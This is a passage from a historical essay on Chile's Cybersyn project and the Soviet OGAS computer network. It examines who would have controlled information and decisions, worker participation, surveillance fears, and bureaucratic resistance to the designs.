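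The engineers had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees, but Medina found that in the factories they often talked down to workers or ignored them and dealt directly with management. The coup cut off the training programmes before they had any effect, and most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed. The account of the engineers' behaviour comes from an interview given thirty years later by Kohn, who modelled only textile plants. However, he had already complained to Beer in April 1973 that people accepted the work only as a tool for more effective traditional management. He feared that it might end in "a new increase in bureaucracy".

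Medina concludes that Cybersyn entrenched management practices that had kept workers out of decisions before Allende's presidency. This seems a little strong, because few managers used the system, so it can't have entrenched very much. A safer conclusion is that the modelling visits followed the existing hierarchy and the finished system would probably have preserved it. Even "social unease" was measured by how many employees were at work, which made workers something to monitor. A worker with a grievance could affect the figure by staying at home, but no one in Santiago could learn from it what the grievance was.

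Beer pressed the point harder as the project went on. He recommended that workers design the models themselves, since nobody was better qualified "than the man whose life is spent working in it", and he drafted a letter to Allende on the subject. The case for this was practical as well as political. If looms kept stopping because the yarn was poor, a weaver would know this and might ask for a measure of yarn quality. A visiting engineer might record only the lost cloth, which would make the weaving shed look responsible. Schwember was more cautious in a paper he published after the coup. He wrote that workers should have effective channels to every level of the system, but that they should also learn to accept expert advice, and even to demand it, so as to "avoid confusion of their role".

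### Whom the operations room was for

The controls in the operations room show which users its designers had in mind. Each chair had ten large geometric buttons on its right armrest instead of a keyboard. Beer said the buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees, so that it would not become a "sanctum sanctorum for a government elite". He also said they would suit men who had never learned to type, by getting rid of "the girl between themselves and the machinery". Medina points out that these men included officials who had secretaries.

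Beer thought that a man should be able to thump a button to emphasise a point, but the team could not obtain the right parts and the finished buttons moved only three millimetres. The left armrest held an ashtray and a place for a drink. According to Ian Erik Smith's review of Medina's book, someone had suggested a gentlemen's club as a model for the room's style. The designers imagined the room being used by men accustomed to meetings, though none of these features would have stopped a textile worker from using it.

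The room also depended on people who did not have a seat in it. Secretaries probably typed the factories' telexes. A technician behind the wall looked after the slide projectors and slotted printed labels into the alarm panels by hand. Medina argues that by designing the room to work without a typist, the team showed that "worker" meant a man on the factory floor and left out clerical staff, many of whom were women. Yet the surviving photographs of people in the room show women and children.

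The seating was fairly egalitarian for those who did get in. The seven chairs faced inwards, and the designers chose an odd number to prevent tied votes. But any user could press a button that locked everyone else out of the main displays until he released it. The team hoped to build more such rooms around the country, and access would have depended on where they were and who controlled entry. They built only one, in Santiago, and Allende later wanted to move it to the presidential palace, where factory workers could not easily have visited it.

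### The power workers gained by other means

Chilean workers gained power in these years, mostly through committees inside their factories. With help from Chile's national labour organisation, Zimbalist spent a year surveying 40 randomly selected factories in the nationalised sector. The official scheme gave each firm an administrative council of five workers' representatives, five state representatives and a state-appointed administrator, so the state had a majority of six to five. Zimbalist found that only a handful of the largest firms followed the scheme. In the great majority, workers' representatives held more than half the seats. Where they did not, several of the state's representatives came from the factory's own workforce, and the workers often chose the administrator themselves.

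Below the council, production committees dealt with problems in each section of the plant. They sent suggestions upwards through a coordinating committee headed by the president of the largest union. Union leaders could not otherwise serve as workers' representatives, because the scheme's designers wanted the unions to stay free to defend workers against the state. Some unions saw the new committees as rivals. Where unions opposed the committees, participation failed to start or did not develop properly.

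Workers quickly took over matters such as safety, hiring, firing and scheduling, then job rotation, maintenance, quality control and the choice of technology. The ratio of the highest wage in a factory to the lowest, which had typically been 30 or 40, fell to between 5 and 11. Output per worker stayed the same or rose in 32 of the 40 factories, and in 14 of them it rose by more than 6 per cent a year.

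Zimbalist also found that production was better where participation was greater. Participation depended most on how politically active the workers were, and very little on the firm's size or technology. These results need caution because the labour organisation that helped with the survey had an interest in a favourable answer, and well-run factories may have made participation easier, rather than participation improving production. Medina, by contrast, describes an industrial sector in which firms hired more people than they had work for and productivity began to fall. But the figures on council seats are less doubtful, and they show a much larger shift of authority than Cybersyn achieved on the factory floor.

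Workers had the most difficulty with financial decisions. Their representatives took an informed part in decisions about investment, production plans and prices only in the most advanced factories. Elsewhere they left these to the technical and professional staff. Such decisions also depended on what was happening in other factories, which was the kind of information Cybersyn collected. A mill's council could rearrange its own looms, but to plan next month's output it needed to know how much yarn the spinning plants would have. If the engineers had given these councils the daily results and explained how to read them, Cybersyn might have helped workers with the decisions they found hardest. But the committees and Cybersyn developed at the same time with very little contact.

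### The truck owners' strike of October 1972

The strike began when an association of 40,000 truck owners tried to stop the government from creating a state trucking company to compete with them. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials and blocked roads, sometimes violently, so that others could not either. Shopkeepers, professional associations, bank clerks and some student groups joined in, and many business owners locked out their own workers. According to Medina, the strikers had substantial financial support from the United States government. They hoped to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup.

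Flores proposed a central command centre in the presidential palace for the president, the cabinet, the coalition's party leaders and representatives of the national labour federation, each of whom could act through their own organisation. He also set up specialised centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Some of these were at the economy ministry or at CORFO, which could handle more messages than anywhere else. Telex machines linked them all to the palace. Many of the machines were already in place for Cybersyn, and the government extended the network beyond industry, from Arica in the far north to Punta Arenas in the far south.

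Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Twenty machines ran at once in CORFO's industrial command centre. Officials learned from the messages which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and which places were running short of fuel or materials, so they could send trucks where they were most needed. Gustavo Silva, who ran energy at CORFO, told Medina that officials had used the network to coordinate 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 were on strike.

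None of this needed the statistical software or the operations room, which was still unfinished. People could report a blocked bridge by telex in plain words, which they could not have done with any set of five production indicators. Flores and Beer both liked to say that "information without action is waste," and Cybersyn had this problem in the factories, where reports arrived and nobody did much about them. The telex network avoided it because most of the people receiving the messages were senior enough to act at once.

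People who used the network, inside and outside the project, agree that it helped the government to survive. They were hardly neutral, and nobody can know how the government would have managed with telephones alone. By Silva's numbers, even 200 perfectly directed trucks could have replaced only a small part of the country's normal transport, so the network must have helped mainly by letting officials choose what to carry first. It could not make the owners return to work, and the strike lasted until 2 November. Under the settlement, Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet.

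The strike raised the team's standing far more than any factory model had. Flores believed it was why Allende made him economy minister, and a few days after it ended, Schwember wrote to Beer, "The growth of our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination."

### Did the network centralise control?

During the strike, ministers in Santiago clearly held control, since they were deciding where individual trucks should go. That was a sensible response to an emergency. Workers had some representation at the top because the labour federation had a place in the central command centre, but little is known about how much its delegates could influence decisions. The daily report to the palace was the more lasting change. It gave the government a view of production that no previous Chilean government had had, while factory managers had no comparable view of what ministers were doing.

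Meanwhile, workers were coordinating production differently, through the *cordones industriales* (industrial belts), which were councils of delegates from neighbouring factories in different industries. The first formed in the Cerrillos district of Santiago in mid-1972, and others formed during the October strike. Their members kept factories running after the owners had closed them, shared materials and transport, and helped distribute goods in the surrounding neighbourhoods. A delegate who reported that his plant was short of fuel could sit in the meeting that decided how to respond. The people who supplied the information therefore also saw the results and acted on them, which was close to what Beer had hoped Cybersyn would allow.

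A cordón, however, knew only what was happening in its own district. It had no way to learn that a road 800 kilometres to the south was blocked or that a port had spare diesel, which the telex network could readily report. The two could have complemented each other, with neighbouring factories settling what they could among themselves and asking the centre for the rest. But the cordones had uneasy relations with the government. They wanted to keep the factories that workers had occupied, and in January 1973 they protested when the government proposed to return some of them to their owners. A minister had reasons to value the workers' initiative during a strike and to fear it afterwards, and he could trust a telex room under his control much more.

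The opposition organised a second truck owners' strike in August 1973. The government again used the telex network to find available trucks, stocks of goods and open roads, but the network could not protect the drivers. The violence was worse this time. Opponents attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and by mid-August 20 people had died. Growing numbers of factory workers joined the Movement of the Revolutionary Left and began to prepare for armed conflict. Allende made Flores, now 30, general secretary of the government, in charge of all its communications.

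### Two lessons from the same strike

The October strike made Flores doubt how much technology could do. He still thought Cybersyn useful, but he came to see, as Medina puts it, that it could not regulate problems as large as Chile's had become. Even a complete system could not have remedied runaway inflation, lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or hoarding, let alone a coup. He still valued his reputation as a scientist, though. Schwember reported in November 1972 that Flores, newly a minister, hoped to win support through "a certain myth" about his qualifications.

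Beer drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to extend cybernetics to much more of Chilean life. In December 1972 he redrew the project on a larger scale, starting with the Chilean people and ending with the economy ministry, with Cybersyn as just one input. He wanted to regulate distribution and consumption as well as production, and he thought building socialist values into the design could change relations between people at work. By February 1973 he was writing that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed".

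Flores was right about the immediate danger. The system measured the flow of materials through factories, and the government was losing control of almost everything else. Beer later conceded part of this, writing that the model could not represent changes in economic management unrelated to legal ownership. That would include many of the changes workers were making in their own factories. But Beer had also noticed that the strike had proved the network's value to ministers, who would be the ones to benefit unless somebody deliberately gave workers a share in it. Flores, who was trying to save the government, had less time for this concern.

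### The charge of surveillance

Chileans first heard much about Cybersyn from hostile newspapers and magazines. A few weeks after the London *Observer* reported that a computer was running Chile, the newsmagazine *Ercilla* published an article on "Mr. Beer's Big Brother". In February 1973 the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* said that the government "controls us by computer" and warned that it would use the system for political as well as economic ends. Left-wing and scientific publications in Britain also accused the project of centralising power at the expense of the Chilean people. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised the previous Chilean government, wrote to *New Scientist* that the whole concept was "beastly". He also refused to believe that the system existed as described, calling it only "a bad dream".

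Beer replied in a lecture that February that he was "making the maximum effort towards the devolution of power" and that his inventions were the "people's tools", designed for Chilean workers and in consultation with them. This was an honest account of his intentions but much too generous about what the engineers were doing in the factories.

The press was wrong in other ways. Cybersyn kept no files on individuals, and in early 1973 it covered far too little of the economy to control anybody. Its data, such as a mill's stock of polyester, would not have helped the police find dissidents. The press's criticism of how information flowed was better founded. Information went from factories to the capital, and neither workers nor the public could see what officials did with it.

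Another of Beer's projects, Project Cyberfolk, raised the surveillance problem more directly. In March 1972 he proposed installing meters in a representative sample of Chilean homes. People watching a political speech on television would turn the meter to show their pleasure or displeasure, and the government or the studio would see the response in real time. Beer believed this would help a government respond to public demands instead of repressing them, but he said little about how the signals would travel. A single total would have kept viewers anonymous, while separate records for each home would have given a less tolerant government a list of people who disliked its speeches. That choice would have mattered far more than Beer's good intentions, and he tended to leave such details to others.

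### After the coup

After the coup of 11 September 1973, the armed forces tried several times to understand how Cybersyn worked. They summoned members of the team for questioning, along with computer experts who had never worked on the project, then gave up and dismantled the operations room. One soldier stabbed the slides for its screens with a knife. On the day of the coup, team members had left CORFO's headquarters carrying project documents. Gui Bonsiepe, who had led the design of the room, later fled across the Andes with papers hidden in the back of his car. The graphic designer Pepa Foncea burned books and documents that might have put her or her colleagues in danger.

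The new government had little economic use for the system in any case. Cybersyn was supposed to help the state run industry and raise production without unemployment, but by 1975 the junta had adopted a programme of privatisation, wage freezes and cuts that would put 80,000 government employees out of work.

This does not settle whether the same design could have served a dictatorship that wanted to keep its factories. Beer regarded cybernetics as neutral, and several people with no interest in Chilean socialism thought Cybersyn might suit them. General Carlos Prats, the head of the armed forces, visited the operations room with Allende and was interested in its military uses, although he was loyal to the constitution. Beer said that members of opposition parties had written to congratulate him on the design, except for the worker participation. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil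 and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, and he told Espejo, "You can see what a false position I am in."

In a paper of April 1973, Beer argued that the danger lay in using only parts of the system. If officials kept the tools that suited them and dropped the rest, they would have "an old system of government with some new tools", and the tools might become "instruments of oppression". He thought the whole system would be safe because it limited intervention and gave workers a place. Smith, who reviewed Medina's book, disagrees. He argues that even the full design let people do as they wished only so long as the state could easily neutralise the effects, which is a poor sort of freedom. Smith is partly right, since Beer's rules always allowed the centre to step in eventually. But he doesn't account for the fact that a manager who has two weeks to solve a problem in his own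 way is in a better position than one who has to obey an order the same afternoon.

Beer's own defence has a more practical weakness. An engineer chose how long a manager was protected from intervention, and a dictator's engineer could have set that time to zero. Even under Allende, the results apparently went straight to CORFO, without any change to the machines. The software also didn't require engineers to consult workers.

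A dictatorship would still have depended on figures from the factories, and frightened managers have even more reason than busy ones to send in false numbers. It would also have needed quite different data to watch individuals. The telex network would have been easier to adapt, because it could carry any message an operator typed. *Peoples Dispatch* reports that the writer Evgeny Morozov sees eerie similarities between Cybersyn's network and that of Operation Condor, the campaign in which South American dictatorships, including Chile's, helped one another hunt down and kill their left-wing opponents. Both relied on telex, which Condor's organisers could use without Beer's software or theory. This is no evidence that one network grew out of the other, since telex was the obvious way to send written messages quickly in the 1970s.

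## Who would have run the Soviet economy under the first OGAS design?

A new state committee in Moscow would have gained the most from the first OGAS design, which Glushkov's group completed in 1964. It would have managed a national network of computing centres and, through it, the figures that planners and ministers relied on. Party leaders would still have chosen the country's economic goals, and factories would still have supplied the data. The offices in between, which collected figures and passed them up, stood to lose the most.

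### Kitov and the army's computers

The idea of a national network came from an army officer, Colonel Anatoly Kitov, who had founded the Defence Ministry's Computing Centre No. 1 in 1954. In a 1958 booklet he proposed connecting computing centres across the country so that officials could use their results to plan and manage the economy. On 7 January 1959 he proposed it in a letter to the Party leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, ordered a commission under Aksel Berg, an admiral and former deputy defence minister, to study the idea. The commission approved all of Kitov's proposals, according to Ogandzhanyan and Prokhorov in the collection *Анатолий Иванович Китов* (2021). But the government's decree that December ordered only new types of computer for economic analysis, planning and statistics, and left out the network.

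By then Kitov had written to Khrushchev a second time, in the autumn of 1959, proposing a single network for the economy and the armed forces. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that military computing centres would have little military information to process in peacetime, so they could work on economic problems and switch back in a war. This would have saved the cost of a second network, but civilian planners would have depended on machines that the army could reclaim. The military did not want civilian work on its premises. After the second letter, Kitov lost his Party membership and his post at the computing centre.

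It is less clear what Kitov was punished for. The 2021 collection, which his son co-edited, is a tribute meant to restore his reputation. In September 1960 the Party's main journal, *Kommunist*, published an article in which Kitov, Berg and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov again called for a national network, so the network itself was evidently not a forbidden subject. He was more likely punished for the plan to share the army's machines, or for going over his commanders' heads.

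The *Kommunist* article promised that computers would cut supply planning from three or four months to three days and halve the administrative staff. Nobody had run such a system, so these were guesses. Kitov's 1961 article *Кибернетика и управление народным хозяйством* described a civilian network more fully. Each large centre would serve all the main institutions in its territory, including the regional economic council, the State Bank's branches and the statistical offices. Kitov thought this would be much cheaper than putting a small machine in every office. At first people would carry data to the centres by hand, and later communication lines would transmit it.

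Each centre would also have employed scientists to study how the local offices worked and introduce better methods. The network's staff would therefore have advised the officials whose figures they processed, and an official with something to hide might have seen them as inspectors.

### The 1964 design

On 21 May 1963 the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree on computers in the economy. The decree ordered the design of a Unified State Network of Computing Centres. That September the government set up an interdepartmental scientific council to oversee the work. Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, led the council.

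The leadership had good reason to want help. Safronov (2024), in *Академия наук и новые подходы к планированию народного хозяйства в СССР*, describes the confusion after regional economic councils took over industry in 1957. In May 1958, ten of the 67 councils in the Russian republic had still not submitted that year's construction plans, so the republic's planners did not know what was being built. In two months of 1959, 5,000 people travelled from the councils to the republic's Gosplan to press for decisions. New East Digital Archive reports that by 1960 about 3 million officials were trying to keep track of economic information. One forecast held that meeting the growth targets would, within 20 years, require a bureaucracy as large as the entire working population, which was a good argument for using computers.

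The scientists proposed three levels:

- Enterprises and other organisations would have computing centres or points for collecting data.
- Hub centres in large industrial cities would process the data from their regions.
- A head centre in Moscow would run the network and directly serve the highest government bodies.

According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the network Glushkov had in mind in 1962 would have had up to 20,000 local centres and several hundred regional ones, used existing and new telephone lines, and taken 30 years to complete. Кутейников puts the original project's estimated cost at 5 billion roubles. The scientists insisted that a new state committee under the Council of Ministers should manage the network.

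This structure suited the regional councils because a steelworks and a textile mill in the same city answered to the same council and could send their figures to the same hub. Under the old ministries, the steelworks would have reported to one office in Moscow and the mill to another. The network would also have let Moscow compare regions, which it needed to do because councils tended to favour their own factories. In principle, the head centre could find out if one region had spare steel while a plant in the next stood idle.

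The designers allowed a government department to have its own specialised system only in exceptional cases. This avoided paying for the same work twice, but it left the departments with little to gain. Кутейников finds that the scientists had studied the economy's computing needs carefully but completely ignored the interests of individual departments. Ignoring those interests was risky even in 1964, before the ministries returned.

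### What the new committee would have controlled

Of the six points of control, the committee would have had the strongest claim to the machines, the model and the results. It would have run the state-funded centres, and its staff would have processed the figures before any minister saw them. It would probably also have set the rules for describing the economy, although scientific institutes would have done much of the mathematical work.

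Kitov wanted one system of coded documents, running from the working drawing of a product to totals for the whole country, so somebody had to decide how much detail to drop at each level. If a hub added the output of ten mills together, planners in Moscow would see a fall in cloth production but not which mill had caused it. If the hub passed on all ten figures, they could question each director. A technical rule about adding up figures would therefore have determined how much independence a mill had in practice.

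Enterprises would have kept control over the original data. The network could have caught some false reports, such as a spinning plant claiming to have sent 100 tonnes of yarn when the mill recorded receiving only 80. It would have been much worse at detecting unused capacity, because no other enterprise had a record of what a factory could have made but didn't.

The government and the regional councils would have kept the formal authority to act. But a council that disagreed with a calculated plan would have had to argue against figures it could not recalculate without the network. Real authority would probably have moved towards the committee, even though the Council of Ministers stood above it and it had no right to command any factory.

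Glushkov delegated some power at his own institute. In his memoir, he recalls refusing to overturn a deputy's decisions about flats, because a director who had heard a five-minute complaint should not cancel work that had taken an hour and a half. He also admits that this method worked less well with three or more levels of management. His deputies would not delegate housing decisions any further, because housing was "a question of the real power in the institute". He was describing an institute, but his planned network also had three levels, and its regional officials would have had control of much more than housing to protect.

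### A million clerks and the State Bank

The 1964 design included an estimate that automation could release up to a million people from accounting, statistics, planning and management, especially from the offices that arranged supplies. The designers wrote that, after retraining, "all these people" could move into direct production. If New East's count of 3 million officials covers the same kinds of job, up to a third of them would have moved. The estimate may have seemed cautious, because Kitov had cited foreign cases in which computers cut administrative staff by 80 to 90 per cent.

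The designers saw this as a way to save labour. Bookkeepers facing a move to the factory floor would probably not have welcomed it, and department heads would have lost staff and probably influence. The change would also have removed many of the people who kept the plan working. Planners and managers relied on personal favours to get around official channels. A supply clerk who knew of a spare load of steel could send it to a factory that the plan had overlooked, or give it to a friend. An automated system might have ended both practices, and the designers would then have needed another way to correct the plan's mistakes.

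Kitov wanted to automate the State Bank early because its branches already received information from enterprises throughout the country. He thought the most important benefit would be closer and faster control over individual enterprises and the whole economy. Payment records could also help check enterprises' reports, because a director can overstate output more easily than invent a payment that doesn't appear in the buyer's account.

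Glushkov also wanted to replace citizens' cash with electronic payments, but this idea was not in the 1964 design. It would have changed the project's political character, because a network meant to monitor factories would also have given whoever ran it a record of what each person earned and bought.

### Prices that could replace orders

A group of mathematical economists proposed another way to address the planners' difficulties: calculating prices that would lead enterprises to make the right choices for themselves. Their method was linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had proposed in 1939. It finds the best use of limited resources when inputs and outputs rise in proportion. Kantorovich sent Gosplan a paper in 1943 on changing how it judged enterprises, but officials rejected his proposals.

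Safronov thinks Kantorovich failed because he had no allies, and credits the economist Vasily Nemchinov with finding them. Nemchinov founded a laboratory in 1958 and took charge of a council on mathematics in economics in 1960. The May 1963 decree that ordered the computer network also created the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, with Nikolai Fedorenko as director.

An invented example shows how their prices would have worked. Suppose the country has 100 tonnes of steel and three factories that could each use up to 60 tonnes. The second column gives the value of what each factory makes from one tonne, minus its other costs.

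| Factory | Value per tonne of steel (roubles) | Steel in the best plan (tonnes) | Profit per tonne if steel costs 400 roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 500 | 60 | 100 |
| Pumps | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Bed frames | 300 | 0 | −100 |

The best plan produces goods worth 500 × 60 + 400 × 40 = 46,000 roubles. One more tonne of steel would go to the pump factory and raise the total to 46,400, so the optimal price of steel is 400 roubles. At that price, the tractor factory's director would choose to buy all the steel the factory can use and the bed-frame factory's director would buy none, as the plan requires, so neither needs an order. If the tractor factory's engineers later find a way to save steel at a cost of 300 roubles a tonne, they can tell from the price that it is worth doing.

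But the pump factory breaks even no matter how much steel it takes, so the price alone gives its director no reason to buy exactly 40 tonnes. Nemchinov's scheme allowed for instructions about quantities. In a 1963 booklet, he proposed that enterprises tell the planners what they could produce and at what cost. A calculation covering the whole economy would then distribute state orders among them. Directors could run their factories as they liked so long as they met the orders they had accepted. When technical conditions changed at the enterprises, the planners would recalculate the whole plan.

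Under the scheme, the centre would have issued far fewer orders, but it would still have had to collect the data. To find the price of 400 roubles, someone would need to know what all three factories could do, and by then they would also know the best plan. The factories would also have had a reason to lie. If the pump factory reported a value of 350 roubles per tonne instead of 400, the plan would stay the same but the price of steel would fall to 350. The factory would make 50 roubles on each of its 40 tonnes, or 2,000 roubles in all.

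The scheme also depended on who decided what the goods were worth. If an official raised the value of bed frames from 300 to 450 roubles, the whole 40 tonnes would move from pumps to bed frames. An official could no longer favour a factory by telephone but could still do it by changing a valuation, so Safronov is only partly right to describe the scheme as replacing officials' arbitrary decisions with an impersonal calculation. The 1961 Party programme called for the greatest results at the least cost, a phrase Safronov suspects the mathematical economists helped to put there, but it did not settle what goods were worth relative to each other.

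### Economists against planners

Safronov argues that if the Soviet Union had fully adopted this approach, planning would have passed from Gosplan to the Academy of Sciences. Nemchinov's booklet opened a series on improving planning, and nobody at Gosplan wrote any of the first ten books in the series. When N. I. Kovalev, who ran Gosplan's computing centre, published a book on computers in planning in 1964, a member of Fedorenko's institute wrote a scathing review, which *Izvestia* published under the names of three academicians. In January 1965 nine economists, most of them from the same institute, attacked another of Kovalev's models in a leading economics journal.

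The economists were defending their subject much as a ministry would defend its factories, although Safronov set out to study rivalry between departments, and Kovalev's work may simply have been poor. They were winning in May 1963, when Gosplan's governing board approved an order to prepare the 1966–70 plan with the new methods and with help from the economic institutes. The economists' position weakened after Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

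### Would the network have strengthened Moscow?

The economists needed the cyberneticians because calculating optimal prices took an enormous amount of computing, and the cyberneticians needed a use for a computer network. At a conference in April 1960, the computer designer Isaac Brook argued that mathematical planning would need a network of computing centres. In 1964, a large meeting of economists, mathematicians and cyberneticians endorsed a joint programme. Speakers there told supporters of central planning that mathematics would make planning scientific, and told supporters of decentralisation that mathematics would give managers more freedom.

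The two promises could not both be kept in full. Liberal economists wanted enterprises to respond to prices and profits, and they feared a national network would instead let Moscow supervise each factory more closely. It might also give the leadership an excuse to put off reform, since better computers would seem to make the old system work.

Kitov had already offered an answer in his 1961 article. He wrote that a single system for processing data did not mean centralising every decision, because separate bodies could use the same data to coordinate their own plans. He also gave a test for where decisions should be made. Central control cannot work if

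time to send the information + time to decide + time to send the answer back > time before the damage becomes irreversible

Local control works only if local staff have the information they need to keep their part of the system stable. Suppose a fault will ruin a furnace within two hours. If Moscow takes three days to reply, the plant must deal with the fault itself, but if a network cuts the reply time to one hour, Moscow can decide what to do. Kitov's test shows what the centre is able to control and gives it no reason to leave any of those decisions to the plants, so a faster network would have increased the number of decisions Moscow could take over.

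The same network could also have given factories better information, and Kitov did want the models of individual industries and regions to have some autonomy. But he also called centralised management one of the main advantages of the Soviet system and expected the network to realise it more fully. Glushkov's plan put thousands of computers outside Moscow, which would have made the computing less centralised but did not settle who could overrule whom. The economists' fear therefore seems better founded than the cyberneticians' reassurance. Later events give it some support. Peters finds that Soviet cybernetics attracted reformers under Khrushchev but came to reaffirm the Party's centralised management under Brezhnev. That change owed much to politics, though, and nobody had built the 1964 network.

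The economists' programme would have moved some decisions from Moscow to factory directors, but no further. Neither group said much about workers' control. In his 1961 article, Kitov mentions "self-managing associations" only when he paraphrases the Party programme, which promised to fit them into a single planned economy. He then turns to computers and communication lines without saying what such an association would decide or whether its members would see the results. Nemchinov's scheme would have let directors choose how to fill an order, but workers would have had no more say than before over the order, the prices or the director.

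## Why did Soviet ministries reject that design, and what did they make of it?

The Presidium of the Council of Ministers, a small group of the government's most senior members, turned down the 1964 design in July 1965 and told the TsSU and other state bodies to rework it. Most of the industrial ministries could not have rejected it themselves because they did not exist at the time. They were restored that autumn. Over the next fifteen years, the design changed from a system that would manage the economy to one that would supply figures to the offices already managing it.

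### The decision of July 1965

The records of the Presidium's discussion are closed, so the best clues to its reasons are in the design itself. A new state committee would have processed the figures before ministers saw them, and up to a million office workers would have had to change jobs. Кутейников thinks a reorganisation on this scale was bound to alarm officials. The economist Grigory Khanin, whose work he discusses, suspects officials feared that the scientists would use the network to uncover gigantic distortions in the official economic figures.

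If Khanin is right, the TsSU had the most to fear, since it compiled those figures. Asking it to rework the design would then look like a way to stop the project. But the TsSU already had calculating stations and staff who could run them, so a government that only wanted a cheaper network might have made the same choice.

The timing suggests another reason. In September 1965 the Party's Central Committee announced an economic reform that brought back the ministries and gave enterprises stronger financial incentives. The ministers who met in July probably knew that a change like this was coming. If the regional economic councils had only months left, a network built around them would have been a poor investment, even for ministers who liked computers.

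### What the return of the ministries changed

The scientists had planned their hub centres to suit the regional councils, but each ministry managed one industry across the whole country. Textile officials needed figures from every mill and had little use for figures from a neighbouring steelworks.

The network could still have served the ministries if each hub had sorted its figures by industry, sending the textile figures to one ministry and the steel figures to another. But each ministry would have relied on hubs all over the country that it did not run, and outsiders would have handled its figures first. A minister could avoid this by getting his own computer and having the mills report to it directly. The hubs could also have combined their figures to show each region's whole economy, but the regional councils with the authority to act on that information no longer existed.

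The network had lost its main user in Moscow too. The scientists had ultimately designed it to serve the Supreme Economic Council, which stood above the regional councils, but several dozen ministries now took that council's place. Кутейников says that this decentralised management, by which he means that authority in Moscow was now divided among many more bodies, even though the reform took control of industry away from the regions. Government decrees and design papers soon dropped "unified" from the network's name and called it the State Network of Computing Centres.

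### Two departmental designs, 1966–69

The TsSU's plan to base the network on its own calculating stations would have let it run the machines, decide how to process the data and see the results before anyone else.

Gosplan wrote a rival proposal, which amounted to installing computers in every ministry and its subdivisions. No ministry would have had to hand its figures to the TsSU or to a new committee. Gosplan depended on the ministries when it drew up the national plan, so it had good reason to please them. It was also in a position to judge the TsSU's competing design, and in the autumn of 1966 its chairman, Nikolai Baibakov, ordered a state expert commission to examine it.

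Kuteinikov describes both proposals as the complete opposite of the 1964 design and blames narrow departmental interests. This seems too harsh on the TsSU, which at least proposed a national system, though under its own control. But both bodies planned to use computers to do their existing work faster, whereas Glushkov's group had wanted to automate economic management.

The scientists were also starting to disagree. Glushkov and the economist Nikolai Fedorenko had written a joint article on computers in the economy in 1964, but Conyngham (1980), in *Technology and Decision Making*, finds clear differences between their writings from 1969 and 1972. According to Baltic Worlds, Fedorenko's institute received its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, only in 1967. The institute had no building of its own, so it had to install the machine in a local high school. The institute soon dropped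 the national information system and concentrated on mathematical models of the best plan.

Glushkov kept campaigning. In 1967 he published articles in *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, the official newspapers of the Supreme Soviet and the Party's Central Committee. They probably would not have printed these if the leadership had ruled out a national system.

### Why the leadership came back to the idea

By 1970 the leadership was losing interest in the 1965 reform and returning to administrative orders, campaigns against waste and tighter discipline. Computers seemed to offer a way to improve central control. Conyngham calls OGAS the "technological variant of reform" and a successor to the failed measures of 1965. Ministers who disliked giving enterprises more freedom could present their support for a computer network as support for reform.

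The equipment was also improving. Soviet industry was about to start mass production of the ES series, modelled on the American IBM 360. These machines used integrated circuits and were about ten times as fast as the previous generation. The leadership also knew that the United States planned a 1969 launch of ARPANET, the network from which the internet later grew. Kuteinikov thinks this encouraged the Soviet government to some extent.

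Baltic Worlds gives a different account, in which plans for a national network withered along with economic reform because the network no longer had a definite purpose. That explanation fits Fedorenko's institute, which had wanted the network for a new kind of planning. But the failure of reform gave the government a reason to take up the network again.

### The Politburo meeting

The most famous episode in the history of OGAS is a Politburo meeting in the autumn of 1970. In popular accounts such as the one in New East Digital Archive, Glushkov had been promised the backing of Brezhnev, now the Party's leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the head of the government, but both were away that day. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm whose machine had three programs, which played music when a hen laid an egg, turned the lights on and off, and so on. "This increased egg production,"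 he said, according to Mamali (2017), in *Benjamin Peters, How Not to Network a Nation*. The Politburo declined to adopt the full plan. According to P2P Foundation, Garbuzov saw OGAS as a threat to his ministry.

The story rests largely on Glushkov's memoir, which he dictated more than eleven years later. The computer designer Boris Malinovsky published extracts with his own comments in the 1990s. Glushkov's widow introduced Malinovsky to the tapes, according to Кутейников, while a Kyiv journalist gave him the records, according to the introduction to the memoir's English edition. These accounts may both be true. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky 2010) combines technical history with personal memoir, so Malinovsky was hardly a detached editor.

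At least one detail of Glushkov's account is well supported. He recalled that Kosygin had gone to the funeral of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Nasser died on 28 September, the earliest date that Кутейников considers possible for the meeting. His funeral was on 1 October, the date that an excerpt from Peters's book (2016) gives for the meeting.

Garbuzov's motive is much harder to check, because Glushkov could report what the minister said but could only guess why. Garbuzov could have opposed an enormous and uncertain expense without fearing for his own position. His speech about hens is also unlikely to have decided the matter by itself.

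On 8 October 1970 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree on using computers to improve economic management. It set the aims and deadlines for designing OGAS and named the organisations that would do the work. The decree remained secret until the 1990s, which may be one reason so many people believed the Politburo had killed the project.

Glushkov recalled getting less than he had wanted, which was a new state committee and a large research centre. The meeting instead chose a main administration inside the existing State Committee for Science and Technology, supported by the All-Union Research Institute for Problems of Organisation and Management. The archives support his account, since Кутейников finds both bodies working on OGAS in the following years.

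This greatly changed the balance of power. A state committee directly under the Council of Ministers would at least have had the rank to argue with a minister. An administration inside the science committee could ask ministries to use the same codes or hand over their data, but it probably had little chance of making them do so.

Work continued anyway. In September 1971 *Pravda* published an article by Glushkov on the need for OGAS, and in December 1978 computing centres in Moscow, Riga, Kyiv, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data between their machines. In 1980 Conyngham called the programme the most important large-scale attempt of the past decade to extend control over the Soviet economy.

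P2P Foundation says the 1971 Party congress endorsed only expanding local systems, and that Glushkov then turned to another network plan. But its name for this plan, EGSVT, is almost identical to the Russian initials of the 1964 network. It also says the failure of this later plan led to an attempt by Fedorenko in 1964, which is impossible.

### A compromise at eight times the price

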